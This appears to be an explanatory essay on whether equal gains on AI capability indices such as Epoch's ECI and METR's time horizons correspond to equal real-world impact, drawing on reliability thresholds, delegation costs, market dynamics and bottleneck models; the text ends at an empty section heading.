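# Whether equal steps on AI capability scales correspond to equal real-world impact

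## What does one step on a capability scale mean, and what would equal impact be?

An AI capability scale scores AI models by general ability. One of the most widely used is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI publishes in points. Readers tend to treat a ten-point gain as the same improvement whether a weak model or a strong one makes it. In doing so, they also assume that the gain will have the same effect on productivity, earnings, automation or danger anywhere on the scale. Judging whether that could be true first requires knowing what a point is.

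### From many tests to one number

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. These scores rank models fairly well but measure the gap between two models much less reliably, because the designer's choice of tasks determines how many points a given improvement earns. In *AI benchmarking has a Y axis problem*, Lizka Vaintrob imagines a model that suddenly solves 60 more of the roughly 300 hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath. Its score rises by about 20 percentage points whether a new training method made it far better at mathematics or it gained a single skill that 60 similar problems all required.

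Benchmarks also wear out. A bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, and a good model and a superb one both score 100%, so a benchmark separates models only while they sit somewhere in the middle, as Epoch AI explains. Its remedy is to stitch many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which rests on a single equation:

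score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The larger α is, the faster scores rise as capability passes D. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

A computer estimates C, D and α by searching for the values that best reproduce all the scores at once. Many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, and these overlaps put all the models and benchmarks on a common scale. Epoch uses about 40 benchmarks and scores a model only if it has at least four results.

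The equation doesn't fix the size of the unit or the position of zero. Doubling every C and D while halving every α leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does adding 100 to every C and D. Epoch AI therefore had to choose a scale, and it did so by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. One point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. (In the units that Ho and colleagues used, GPT-5 stood at 2.65.) A score needs a date because Epoch re-estimates every value when new results come in, which can slightly change even an old model's score. Epoch also says it may revisit the two reference points.

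The equation also gives a step its exact meaning. Turned around, it reads:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

The left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Each extra point of capability adds the same amount of log-odds on a given benchmark, wherever the model started. This is the sense in which the ECI is linear, and it is a modest one. Equal steps do not even produce equal gains in marks. The data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, from a version of the index whose newest models dated from September 2025, contain two steps of almost the same size:

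| Step | ECI | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) to Grok 3 | 129.1 to 138.1 | 6% to 56% | 0% to 4% |
| o3-mini (high) to GPT-5 (medium) | 140.5 to 150.0 | 77% to 87% | 11% to 25% |

On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for an American school mathematics contest, the step from GPT-4o to Grok 3 added five times as many points as the step from o3-mini to GPT-5. On FrontierMath, the first step added less than a third as many points as the second. The exact ratios are unreliable because individual models deviate from the fitted curves, but the pattern is what we would expect if scores follow an S-shaped curve, with models gaining most on a test when their capability is close to its difficulty.

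### A scale in hours

METR, a research nonprofit, measures capability in a unit that needs no reference models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on the same tasks, fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes by this method, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

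A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. Models typically finish such tasks several times faster than people do. An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can take over an employee's day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives three reasons: the tasks are self-contained, a program can mark them, and the human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than staff who know it.

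METR's time horizon measure has also hit a ceiling. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models had come close to exhausting it. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and by August Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) described the time horizon as already saturated. METR has since extended the measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports new measurements on much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities still improve exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding.

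### The impact curve

An impact curve, f(C), gives the real-world outcome at each value C of a capability scale. The outcome might be the dollar value of the freelance work that clients accept from a model, or the hours the model saves a programmer each week. Ten-point steps have equal impact when f(C + 10) − f(C) is the same for every C, and this holds for steps of every size only if the curve is a straight line. Later points are worth more than earlier ones if the curve bends upwards, and less if it flattens.

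Three stages connect a score to an outcome: what a model can do, how much people use it, and what results from that use. Suppose a model can draft a sound commercial lease. If law firms let it, clients may pay less, the firms may keep the savings, or leases may get longer. The relationship can become nonlinear at any stage, and the same gain in capability may have one effect in an industry that adopts it within weeks and another in one that waits five years. At present, much of the gap between capability and impact comes from limited use. Epoch AI reports from its own polling that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

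Even capability itself is less settled than an index makes it look, because performance on tests can differ from performance on the job. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from ECI scores with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for real work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from extrapolating the relation between ECI scores and time horizons beyond the range METR could measure, but extrapolation alone seems unlikely to explain a 33-fold difference.

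Epoch does not claim that impact is linear in its index. Its published guidance, still on Epoch AI's website in November 2026, is that a ten-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, but that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI units. Epoch gives the example of the time horizon, which doubled with a gain of about five points when the index was launched. Ho and colleagues had earlier found a similar relationship in their own units. The logarithm of the time horizon was close to linear in capability (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit), with a slope equivalent to one doubling for every four or five ECI points.

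If every five points on the ECI double a model's time horizon, a model with a one-hour horizon reaches 4 hours after gaining ten points and 16 hours after gaining another ten. The first ten-point step adds 3 hours, the second adds 12, and a third would add 48.

If an outcome, such as the value of the work a model can do, rises linearly with the ECI, the two steps are worth the same. If it rises linearly with the time horizon instead, which is plausible because employers pay for labour by the hour, the step from 4 hours to 16 is worth four times the step from 1 hour to 4. The same outcome cannot rise linearly with both, because ECI points would then be a linear function of hours, and they are not. Any outcome that changes with capability must therefore have a nonlinear relationship with at least one of the two scales, and quite possibly with both.

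A natural compromise is to count doublings, which treats every tenfold rise in the time horizon as equal, but some tenfold rises may take much less improvement than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's method assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its human length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relation from the data and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose by a roughly constant amount per doubling elsewhere. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with far less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a factor of ten.

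The choice of scale matters because a company's safety commitments now depend on the rate of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in the safety policy of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic reaches it when AI's own contribution to research has plausibly made capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before that contribution began to matter. METR's investigators judged Anthropic's rate partly from the ECI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports their estimate as roughly double the earlier pace, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. "Twice as fast" means something only if a point gained in 2026 is the same amount of progress as a point gained in 2024, so a different scale could give a different verdict. A developer whose models gained a steady ten points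 a year would show no acceleration on the ECI, but at the launch exchange rate the hours added to the time horizon would quadruple every year.

### Can relabelling dissolve the question?

One objection is that we can make any rising curve straight by renumbering its horizontal axis. Let f(C) be the value of the work a model with capability C can do, and define a new scale C* = f(C). The new scale ranks every model in the same order as the old one, and value is linear in it. If the numbers on a capability scale are only a convention, then whether equal steps have equal impact seems to depend on our choice of numbers rather than on any fact about the world.

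Much of the support for this view comes from Gregory Lewis's essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (4 August 2026). Lewis asks for an interval scale, on which a step of one unit is always the same amount of the thing measured. Degrees Celsius are such a scale for heat, but exam marks are not one for mathematical ability. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but nobody would call them 50% better. A test that is only loosely linked to an ability can still put people in the right order, but the sizes of the gaps between their scores are meaningful only if the link is almost as strict as a law of nature.

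Lewis argues that the ECI has the same problem, because the sizes of its steps come from σ, the S-curve that Epoch picked by convention. Ho and colleagues also tried a clipped straight line, and Lewis points out that the two curves fitted the benchmark data about equally well (R² of 0.864 and 0.868). Without the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, the data determine only the order of the models. Lewis is also unpersuaded that equal steps are equally impressive. In the original analysis, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was possibly twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but many people had felt that the earlier jump was bigger. Ho and colleagues suggested that a stream of releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later jump seem smaller, or that thin data had distorted the estimates for the older models. Lewis thinks the sizes of the gaps are only a product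 of the modelling assumptions.

Lewis also argues against reading hours as amounts of capability, and his reason is a good one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, that one version change (426 minutes) would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers up to and including Opus 4.5 (293 minutes). He grants that the comparison is partly unfair, since Opus 4.6 was somewhat above trend and the estimates at that end of the scale are very uncertain. At an 80% success rate, the change was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. The change also looks quite ordinary when measured in doublings. Going from 293 to 719 minutes is 1.3 doublings, which would be six or seven ECI points at the launch exchange rate.

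The essay's case against reading any of these numbers as amounts of "true capability" is hard to answer. It applies less to the question about impact, which doesn't depend on true capability. The ECI is a published scale with fixed reference models and dated values, and people extrapolate it and cite it in safety assessments in its current form. For that scale and a given measurable outcome, the shape of the curve relating them is a matter of fact, and it may be straight or bent. Anyone can renumber the scale to make the curve straight, but they must first find out what the curve looks like.

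One reader replied to Lewis that even on the kelvin scale, where the units are equal, steps differ in difficulty, since cooling something by one kelvin near absolute zero is far harder than cooling it from 285 kelvins to 284. Even if someone built a perfect interval scale of AI capability, equal steps on it might still have unequal consequences.

Renumbering a scale also can't always make equal steps correspond to equal gains on two outcomes at once. In the table above, the step from GPT-4o to Grok 3 brought 50 percentage points on the school contest problems and 4 on FrontierMath, while the step from o3-mini to GPT-5 brought 10 and 14. A scale proportional to the gains on the contest problems must make the step to Grok 3 five times as large as the step to GPT-5, but a scale proportional to the gains on FrontierMath must make it the smaller of the two. The same constraint applies to wages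 and cyberattacks, or any other pair of outcomes. If a scale is renumbered so that outcome A rises in a straight line, the curve for outcome B has the same shape as a graph of B against A, which is straight only if gains in B are proportional to gains in A. Equal steps on a single scale can therefore have equal impact on every outcome people care about only if gains in all those outcomes are proportional to one another.

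Lewis still thinks some labellings are better than others. He thinks capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in, say, the ECI raised to the power of 250, and he expects that a different S-curve would change the index's fine detail, such as the gap between two neighbouring releases, but not its overall pattern. Where possible, he advises arguing about specific outcomes in their own units instead of general capability, and he considers money the least bad measure. A kink in an impact curve that spans two or three ECI points may be an artefact of how Epoch fitted the index, so only bends that persist over ten or twenty points deserve much weight. Finding such a bend requires an outcome measured in the same way for at least three models, well spread along one dated version of the scale, because a straight line fits any two data points.

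## Why can a small gain in score have a large effect?

A small gain in capability can cause a large change in an outcome when it crosses a critical level. This threshold effect can make an impact curve rise steeply over a short stretch, and it can occur within a single task. For example, a model that gets one step in a hundred wrong will rarely finish a job of several hundred steps, and a model whose work costs more to check than to do by hand isn't worth using until checking gets cheaper.

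### Long chains of steps

Suppose a job has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole job. If mistakes are independent, the model finishes with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ to one half and solving for n gives the length of job that the model finishes half the time:

n = ln 2 / (−ln p)

| Success per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Steps finished half the time |
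|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 0% | 1 |
| 80% | almost 0% | 3 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

The 30 percentage points between 50% and 80% add two steps. The 0.4 points between 99.5% and 99.9% add 555.

Some of this imbalance comes from counting in percentage points, which the ECI doesn't do. Equal gains on the ECI add equal amounts to the log-odds of success, so they multiply the odds by the same factor. The odds at 99%, 99.5% and 99.9% are 99, 199 and 999 to one, and the lengths in the last column are almost exactly 0.7 times those odds. So if success on a single step of the chain follows the same S-curve as benchmark scores, equal gains on the ECI also multiply the length of the chain by the same factor once errors are rare. This would explain why the time horizon doubled with roughly every five points, although that pattern could have other causes.

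*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the formula to show how progress can look slow on short tests while the length of job a model can finish keeps doubling. For that length to rise from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, accuracy per step must rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. The gains in accuracy shrink from 21 percentage points to 4, so a test made up of single steps would seem to show a plateau.

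They then gave models a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tested got the first turn right almost every time, but the larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, whereas a model that stayed at 99% per turn would not have done so until turn 69.

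Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because the record the models worked from included their own earlier mistakes. The more errors Sinha and colleagues planted in that record, the lower accuracy was at turn 100. This also happened with models of more than 200 billion parameters, but not with Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions leading models of 2025 could do in one go with at least 80% success. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, those lengths would imply an accuracy per step of 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point in accuracy would produce an 18-fold difference in length. They regard success on this task as necessary but not sufficient for long real jobs, because a real agent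 chooses among many possible actions and may have several correct plans.

### Do agents have a half-life?

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) applied the same idea to METR's time horizons in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, with its 50% time horizon as the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

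The model also predicts shorter time horizons at higher success rates. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. If the horizon doubles every seven months, agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after they reached 50%. An employer who needs 99% reliability might get no useful work from agents for most of those four years, while the published time horizon doubled six times.

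Ord fitted his curve to METR's data by eye and found that it did roughly as well as METR's own. However, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* puts the 80% horizons at between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% horizons, somewhat shorter than the third that Ord's model predicts. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord dropped his assumption of a constant failure rate and accepted a reanalysis that let the rate change during a task. For every model, the rate fell as the task went on. The reanalysis used a Weibull curve, on which the probability of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if it falls. The models' values of k clustered around 0.6.

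That change makes high reliability much harder to reach. An agent with a 10-hour horizon at 50% would have a 99% horizon of about nine minutes with a constant failure rate, but about 31 seconds with k = 0.6. The type of curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer. Much useful work needs 99% reliability, but Ord concluded that horizons at that level are "deeply uncertain".

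It isn't clear that the failure rate falls within a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per minute, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average failure rate starts at 5.5% per minute. After 30 minutes, nearly all the attempts that haven't failed are at easy tasks, so the average is down to 1.5%, although the rate never changed within any task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curves people have fitted to time-horizon data can't rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Running the same task several times can help show whether the rate changes within tasks or the average falls only because attempts at hard tasks fail sooner. Zhao cites a separate reanalysis of METR's repeated runs that found rising rates, the opposite of what Ord concluded.

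Reading the repeated runs that way also assumes that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this by giving Qwen3-8B chains of simple calculations in which each 24-step chain was the first half of a 48-step chain. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task went on to 96. The biggest cause seems to have been the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. On this task, pⁿ with a fixed p overestimates success on long chains, because p falls as n grows.

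Adding steps to a task lowers the success rate less when errors tend to occur together than when they are independent. If a model either understands a task and gets every step right, or misunderstands it and fails, extra steps don't lower its success rate at all. Real agents seem to be partly like this. As Zhao notes, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Much of an agent's unreliability therefore comes from tasks it consistently fails, and a gain in capability may add tasks it can do one by one instead of making every long task feasible at once.

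Agents can also correct themselves. METR's researchers read a sample of failed runs and thought that newer models were markedly better at adapting to mistakes than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had failed. If a model corrects a share c of its errors, the chance that a step leaves a lasting error is (1 − p)(1 − c). With p = 99% and c = 90%, that chance is 0.1%, and the length of chain the model can finish half the time grows from 69 steps to 693 with no improvement in p. If c then rises to 95%, that length doubles. Self-correction makes the simple formula too pessimistic, but it doesn't remove the threshold effect, because small gains in catching errors have as large an effect as small gains in avoiding them.

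### Jumps made by the marking

The same arithmetic can produce a sudden jump on a test. Suppose a test consists of sums with five-digit answers and gives credit only when every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time scores 3%. At 70% per digit it scores 17%, and at 90% it scores 59%. Each step adds 20 points to the model's accuracy per digit, but the first raises its score by 14 points and the second by 42.

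This point was the subject of a well-known dispute. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models scored no better than chance while models above a certain size did far better. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. But they also warned that requiring long answers to match exactly could make steady improvement look like a jump.

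In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argue that apparent jumps in ability can result from how answers are marked. They took arithmetic problems on which GPT-3 models seemed to improve suddenly, and counted how many pieces of each answer were wrong instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong. The improvement became smooth. Using more test questions, they also found that small models that had seemed to score zero were slightly better than chance. Over 92% of the apparent jumps they examined in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, occurred under two all-or-nothing marking rules.

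Marking accounts for many of the jumps, but later work suggests that it doesn't account for all of them. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), compared models by their loss, which measures how badly they predict text. On some tests, even under continuous marking, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level and then climbed. Schaeffer and other colleagues found in 2024 that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on the probability a model gives to each wrong answer, as well as to the right one.

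All-or-nothing marking is often the right way to measure impact. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person, and a program with one misplaced bracket may not run. Partial credit shows how fast a model's skill is improving, but someone who needs the whole answer benefits only when all of it is right. Partial credit is a much better measure of impact when errors are easy to fix, as when a translator's client can correct one clumsy sentence in a minute.

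### The decision to delegate

Whether a model is reliable enough depends on what its failures cost. Suppose a person can do a task at a cost of H. An AI attempt costs a, checking it costs v, and the person redoes the task whenever the attempt fails. Delegating then costs a + v + (1 − p)H on average, which is less than H when

p > (a + v)/H

With H = $100 and a = $2, the critical success rate is 30% for tasks that cost $28 to check and 80% for tasks that cost $78 to check. A model whose success rate rises from 25% to 35% becomes worth using for the first kind of task but not for the second.

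Use of the AI jumps at the threshold, but savings grow gradually from there. The saving per task is pH − a − v, which is zero at the threshold and grows by a dollar with each additional percentage point of success. If checking costs $28, the threshold is a success rate of 30%, and the employer saves $5 per task at 35% and $15 at 45%.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) did this calculation with measured costs in *GDPval*. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations, in which experts compare a model's output with a professional's without being told which is which. On the 220 tasks they analysed, the professional's work cost $361 on average and an expert's review cost $86. The model's attempt cost less than a dollar, so the break-even point is a win rate of about 24%. The savings below are calculated from those averages, assuming the expert tries the model once and does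 the task by hand when its output isn't better than the professional's.

| Model | Win rate | Average saving per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | −$41 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $19 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $40 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $54 |

All four models are old, but they lie on both sides of the threshold. An employer who had tried GPT-4o would have been right to give up on it and then try again with o4-mini. The break-even win rate for time was about 27%, because a review took 109 minutes and the task took 404. The break-even rate for money was lower, so a model with a 25% win rate would have saved money but lost time.

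Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated the effect of having the expert keep retrying until the model succeeds. The threshold stays the same, but the curve around it gets steeper. GPT-4o would have made the work nearly twice as expensive, while GPT-5 would have cut its cost by almost 40%. These figures probably underestimate the models, because the win rate counts only output that was better than the professional's. When experts reviewed GPT-5's losing entries again, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar".

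The calculation also leaves out the cost of disasters, and experts rated about 3% of those losing entries as catastrophic. Suppose nobody checks the output and each undetected error causes a loss of L. Delegating then costs a + (1 − p)L, and it pays when

p > 1 − (H − a)/L

If H and a are $100 and $2 as before, and an error costs $10,000, the threshold is 99.02%. Improving from 50% to 91% gains the employer nothing. Improving from 99% to 99.9%, which is about the same distance in log-odds, takes the employer from a loss of $2 per task to a saving of $88.

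If an error costs $1 million, the threshold is 99.99%. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) argues that agents with access to a company's records normally face losses this serious, because one mistake can delete a live database. It concludes that greater average reliability doesn't affect adoption as long as a catastrophe remains plausible. That is too strong as a general rule, because some level of reliability is enough for any finite loss, but it does describe a long flat stretch of the impact curve. Making the damage reversible, for example with backups, lowers L and therefore the threshold, which can do more for adoption than a better model.

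An employer who can choose whether to check the AI's work has two thresholds. If a check costs $28 and catches every error, and each error that gets through costs $10,000, the cheapest choice is to do the task by hand when the AI's success rate is below 30%, to delegate and check between 30% and 99.7%, and to delegate without checking above that. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) prove in *Delegation and Verification under AI* that such sudden switches don't depend on these particular numbers. In their model, a worker chooses how often to delegate and how hard to check. For any given amount of checking, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks delegated, so the best share is nearly always all or nothing. A tiny change in the ability of the worker or the AI can then switch the best choice from one to the other. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) reaches a similar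 result for a whole organisation. In its simplest model, the cheapest division of tasks between people and AI changes in discrete steps as the AI's cost falls.

If the worker who decides whether to check doesn't pay the full cost of mistakes, the employer's costs can jump at the threshold. Suppose that the worker bears only $1,000 of the $10,000 loss, as a lost bonus. The worker will stop checking once the AI's success rate passes about 97%. Just below that point, each task costs the employer about $33, including checks and repairs. Just above it, undetected errors raise the cost to about $310, so a slightly better model leaves the employer much worse off. Huang and colleagues' model also shows that a better AI can lead some workers to delegate too much and lower the quality of their work, even though the workers act rationally and make no errors of judgement.

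Some users have to decide once for all their tasks, for example when a company buys a subscription and makes the AI the default tool. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) considers a user who can't tell beforehand which tasks the AI will do badly. The user adopts the AI once R, a measure of its reliability, reaches 1, and then gains 1 − 1/R per task on average. Doubling R from 1 to 2 adds 0.5 to the gain, and doubling it again adds only 0.25. In this model, the impact curve is flat up to the threshold, steepest just after it, and gradually flatter from there.

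### A narrow lead in a market

Competition can make a developer's revenue depend on its model's rank instead of its score. Suppose buyers spend $100 million a year, two models cost the same, and every buyer picks the one with the higher score. A developer that goes from one point behind to one point ahead gains the entire $100 million, and another nine points would add nothing. Similarly, Epoch AI raises the possibility that, if winner-take-all dynamics are very strong, even a small lead over open models could let companies that keep their models' weights private capture most of the value.

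Usage shifts quickly between models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied how software developers and firms bought access to models through Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace offering hundreds of models. On OpenRouter, the most-used model typically held first place for only a few months. The ten most popular models in late 2025 had held 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them had existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point that year. The OECD also describes technological leadership in AI models as repeatedly contested.

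Individual firms behave much as the simple model predicts, giving one model nearly all their business. In any given month, more than half of the firms in the Azure data used a single model, and most of those that used several put over 90% of their usage on one. But different firms choose different models, so the market as a whole is less lopsided. Comparable models led in different kinds of work. Open-source models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores, yet their share of usage stayed below 30%. Their share would have been far higher if buyers looked only at scores and prices.

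A model with a higher score does not always get more use. In early 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9% on a coding benchmark, against 60.4% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Google charged less than half as much for input text. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that usage of Gemini grew fast but stayed below Claude's. The data cover only the first few weeks, when Google was still limiting use of Gemini's free version. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the benchmark missed, or that its brand or its fit with coding tools kept customers loyal.

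Customers switched much more readily within a product family. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell at once, while usage of rival models barely changed. However, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of open models that various companies host, found that older versions remained in use beside newer ones. It also found that the top five of 16 model families took 87.4% of the usage it displayed. Small leads didn't necessarily cause this concentration, since price, habit and existing software could also produce it.

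How much buyers care about having one of the best models depends on what they use it for. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers mostly used models close to the best available, while people doing translation or role-play mostly used much weaker ones. A developer that takes a narrow lead is therefore competing mainly for customers like the programmers. Programmers accounted for nearly half of recent usage on OpenRouter, but probably for a smaller share of AI use elsewhere.

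## Why can a large gain in score have a small effect?

A better model changes little when something other than the model limits the outcome. An office worker's computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the worker isn't 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes this comparison from the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Faster calculation speeds up only a small part of most people's work. The rest is a bottleneck, meaning a part of a job or process that limits the overall gain because the technology doesn't improve it.

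### Speeding up part of a job

Suppose AI makes a share s of a job k times as fast and leaves the rest alone. A job that took one hour now takes (1 − s) + s/k hours, so the whole job goes

1/((1 − s) + s/k)

times as fast. Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. Take a report that needs ten hours of work, six of them spent on drafting that AI can speed up. Doubling the speed of drafting saves three hours, doubling it again saves an hour and a half, and a third doubling saves 45 minutes. The whole job goes 1.43, 1.82 and then 2.11 times as fast. Even instant drafting would leave four hours of other work, so the total can never exceed 2.5. If each ten-point gain on the ECI doubled the speed of drafting, each step would save half as much time as the one before.

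Better models also tend to help with more of the job, and that bends the curve the other way:

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | 8 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.11 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 4.71 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 7.48 | 100 |

When AI helps with 60% of a job, speeding up that part eightfold instead of twofold makes the whole job less than 50% faster. When it helps with 99%, the same improvement makes the whole job nearly four times as fast. The last few percentage points of the job also matter far more than the first few. If AI does its part instantly, extending that part from 90% of the job to 99% raises the overall speedup from 10 times to 100 times. An impact curve can therefore flatten while models get better at work they already do, and steepen when they take on the work that limited overall speed.

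### Tasks that need one another

The formula counts only time, but bad work on one task can also spoil good work on the others. Michael Kremer built an economic model around this in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that productivity in this model is a multiplicative function of skill. Each task has a quality between 0 and 1, and output is proportional to the product of these qualities. The calculation is the same as pⁿ for a long chain of steps, except that the qualities can differ and people may do some of the tasks.

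If a product depends on four tasks and its output is their scores multiplied together, raising one score from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.073 when the other three are at 0.9, almost six times the 0.0125 it adds when they are at 0.5. An AI that writes flawless code does little for a product with a poor design, careless testing and no customer support. If AI improves all four tasks together, going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.067 and going from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.344.

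*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, and machines that can do a task at a given quality. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. In an example from EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, a lawyer who no longer reviews documents can take more care over strategy. Automating one task therefore changes how much an employer gains from automating the next.

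An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. A worker has four days for four tasks, and each day spent on a task adds 0.5 to its quality, up to a maximum of 1. Output is the product of the four qualities, so a day on each task gives 0.0625. Suppose a machine that does one task costs 0.3 in units of output. Buying just one isn't worthwhile, even if it is perfect. The worker could then spend a day and a third on each of the other three tasks, but output would rise to only 0.296, less than the machine costs. Two machines would leave the worker two days for each remaining task, enough to do both perfectly. The employer would therefore buy two machines at once when their quality passes 0.81.

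Improving these machines from 0.2 to 0.8 changes nothing, but improving them from 0.80 to 0.82 raises output more than tenfold, although the employer's gain after paying for the machines still starts at zero. Gans and Goldfarb show more generally that firms may automate in discrete steps, and may have to automate several tasks together, even when the machines improve smoothly. They also conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the tasks left to people become more valuable. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) derives a similar pattern from the order of tasks in a workflow. Returns arrive only once AI quality passes a threshold, so the benefit of further improvement doesn't steadily rise or fall.

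Gans and Goldfarb criticize the exposure index, a common way of predicting how AI will affect an occupation by adding up how well it could do each task. When tasks depend on one another, this sum overstates how many workers AI will displace. A capability index has a related weakness as a guide to impact, because a model can gain ten points from tests of things it already did well enough without improving at the task that limits a particular job.

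### Weak links in the whole economy

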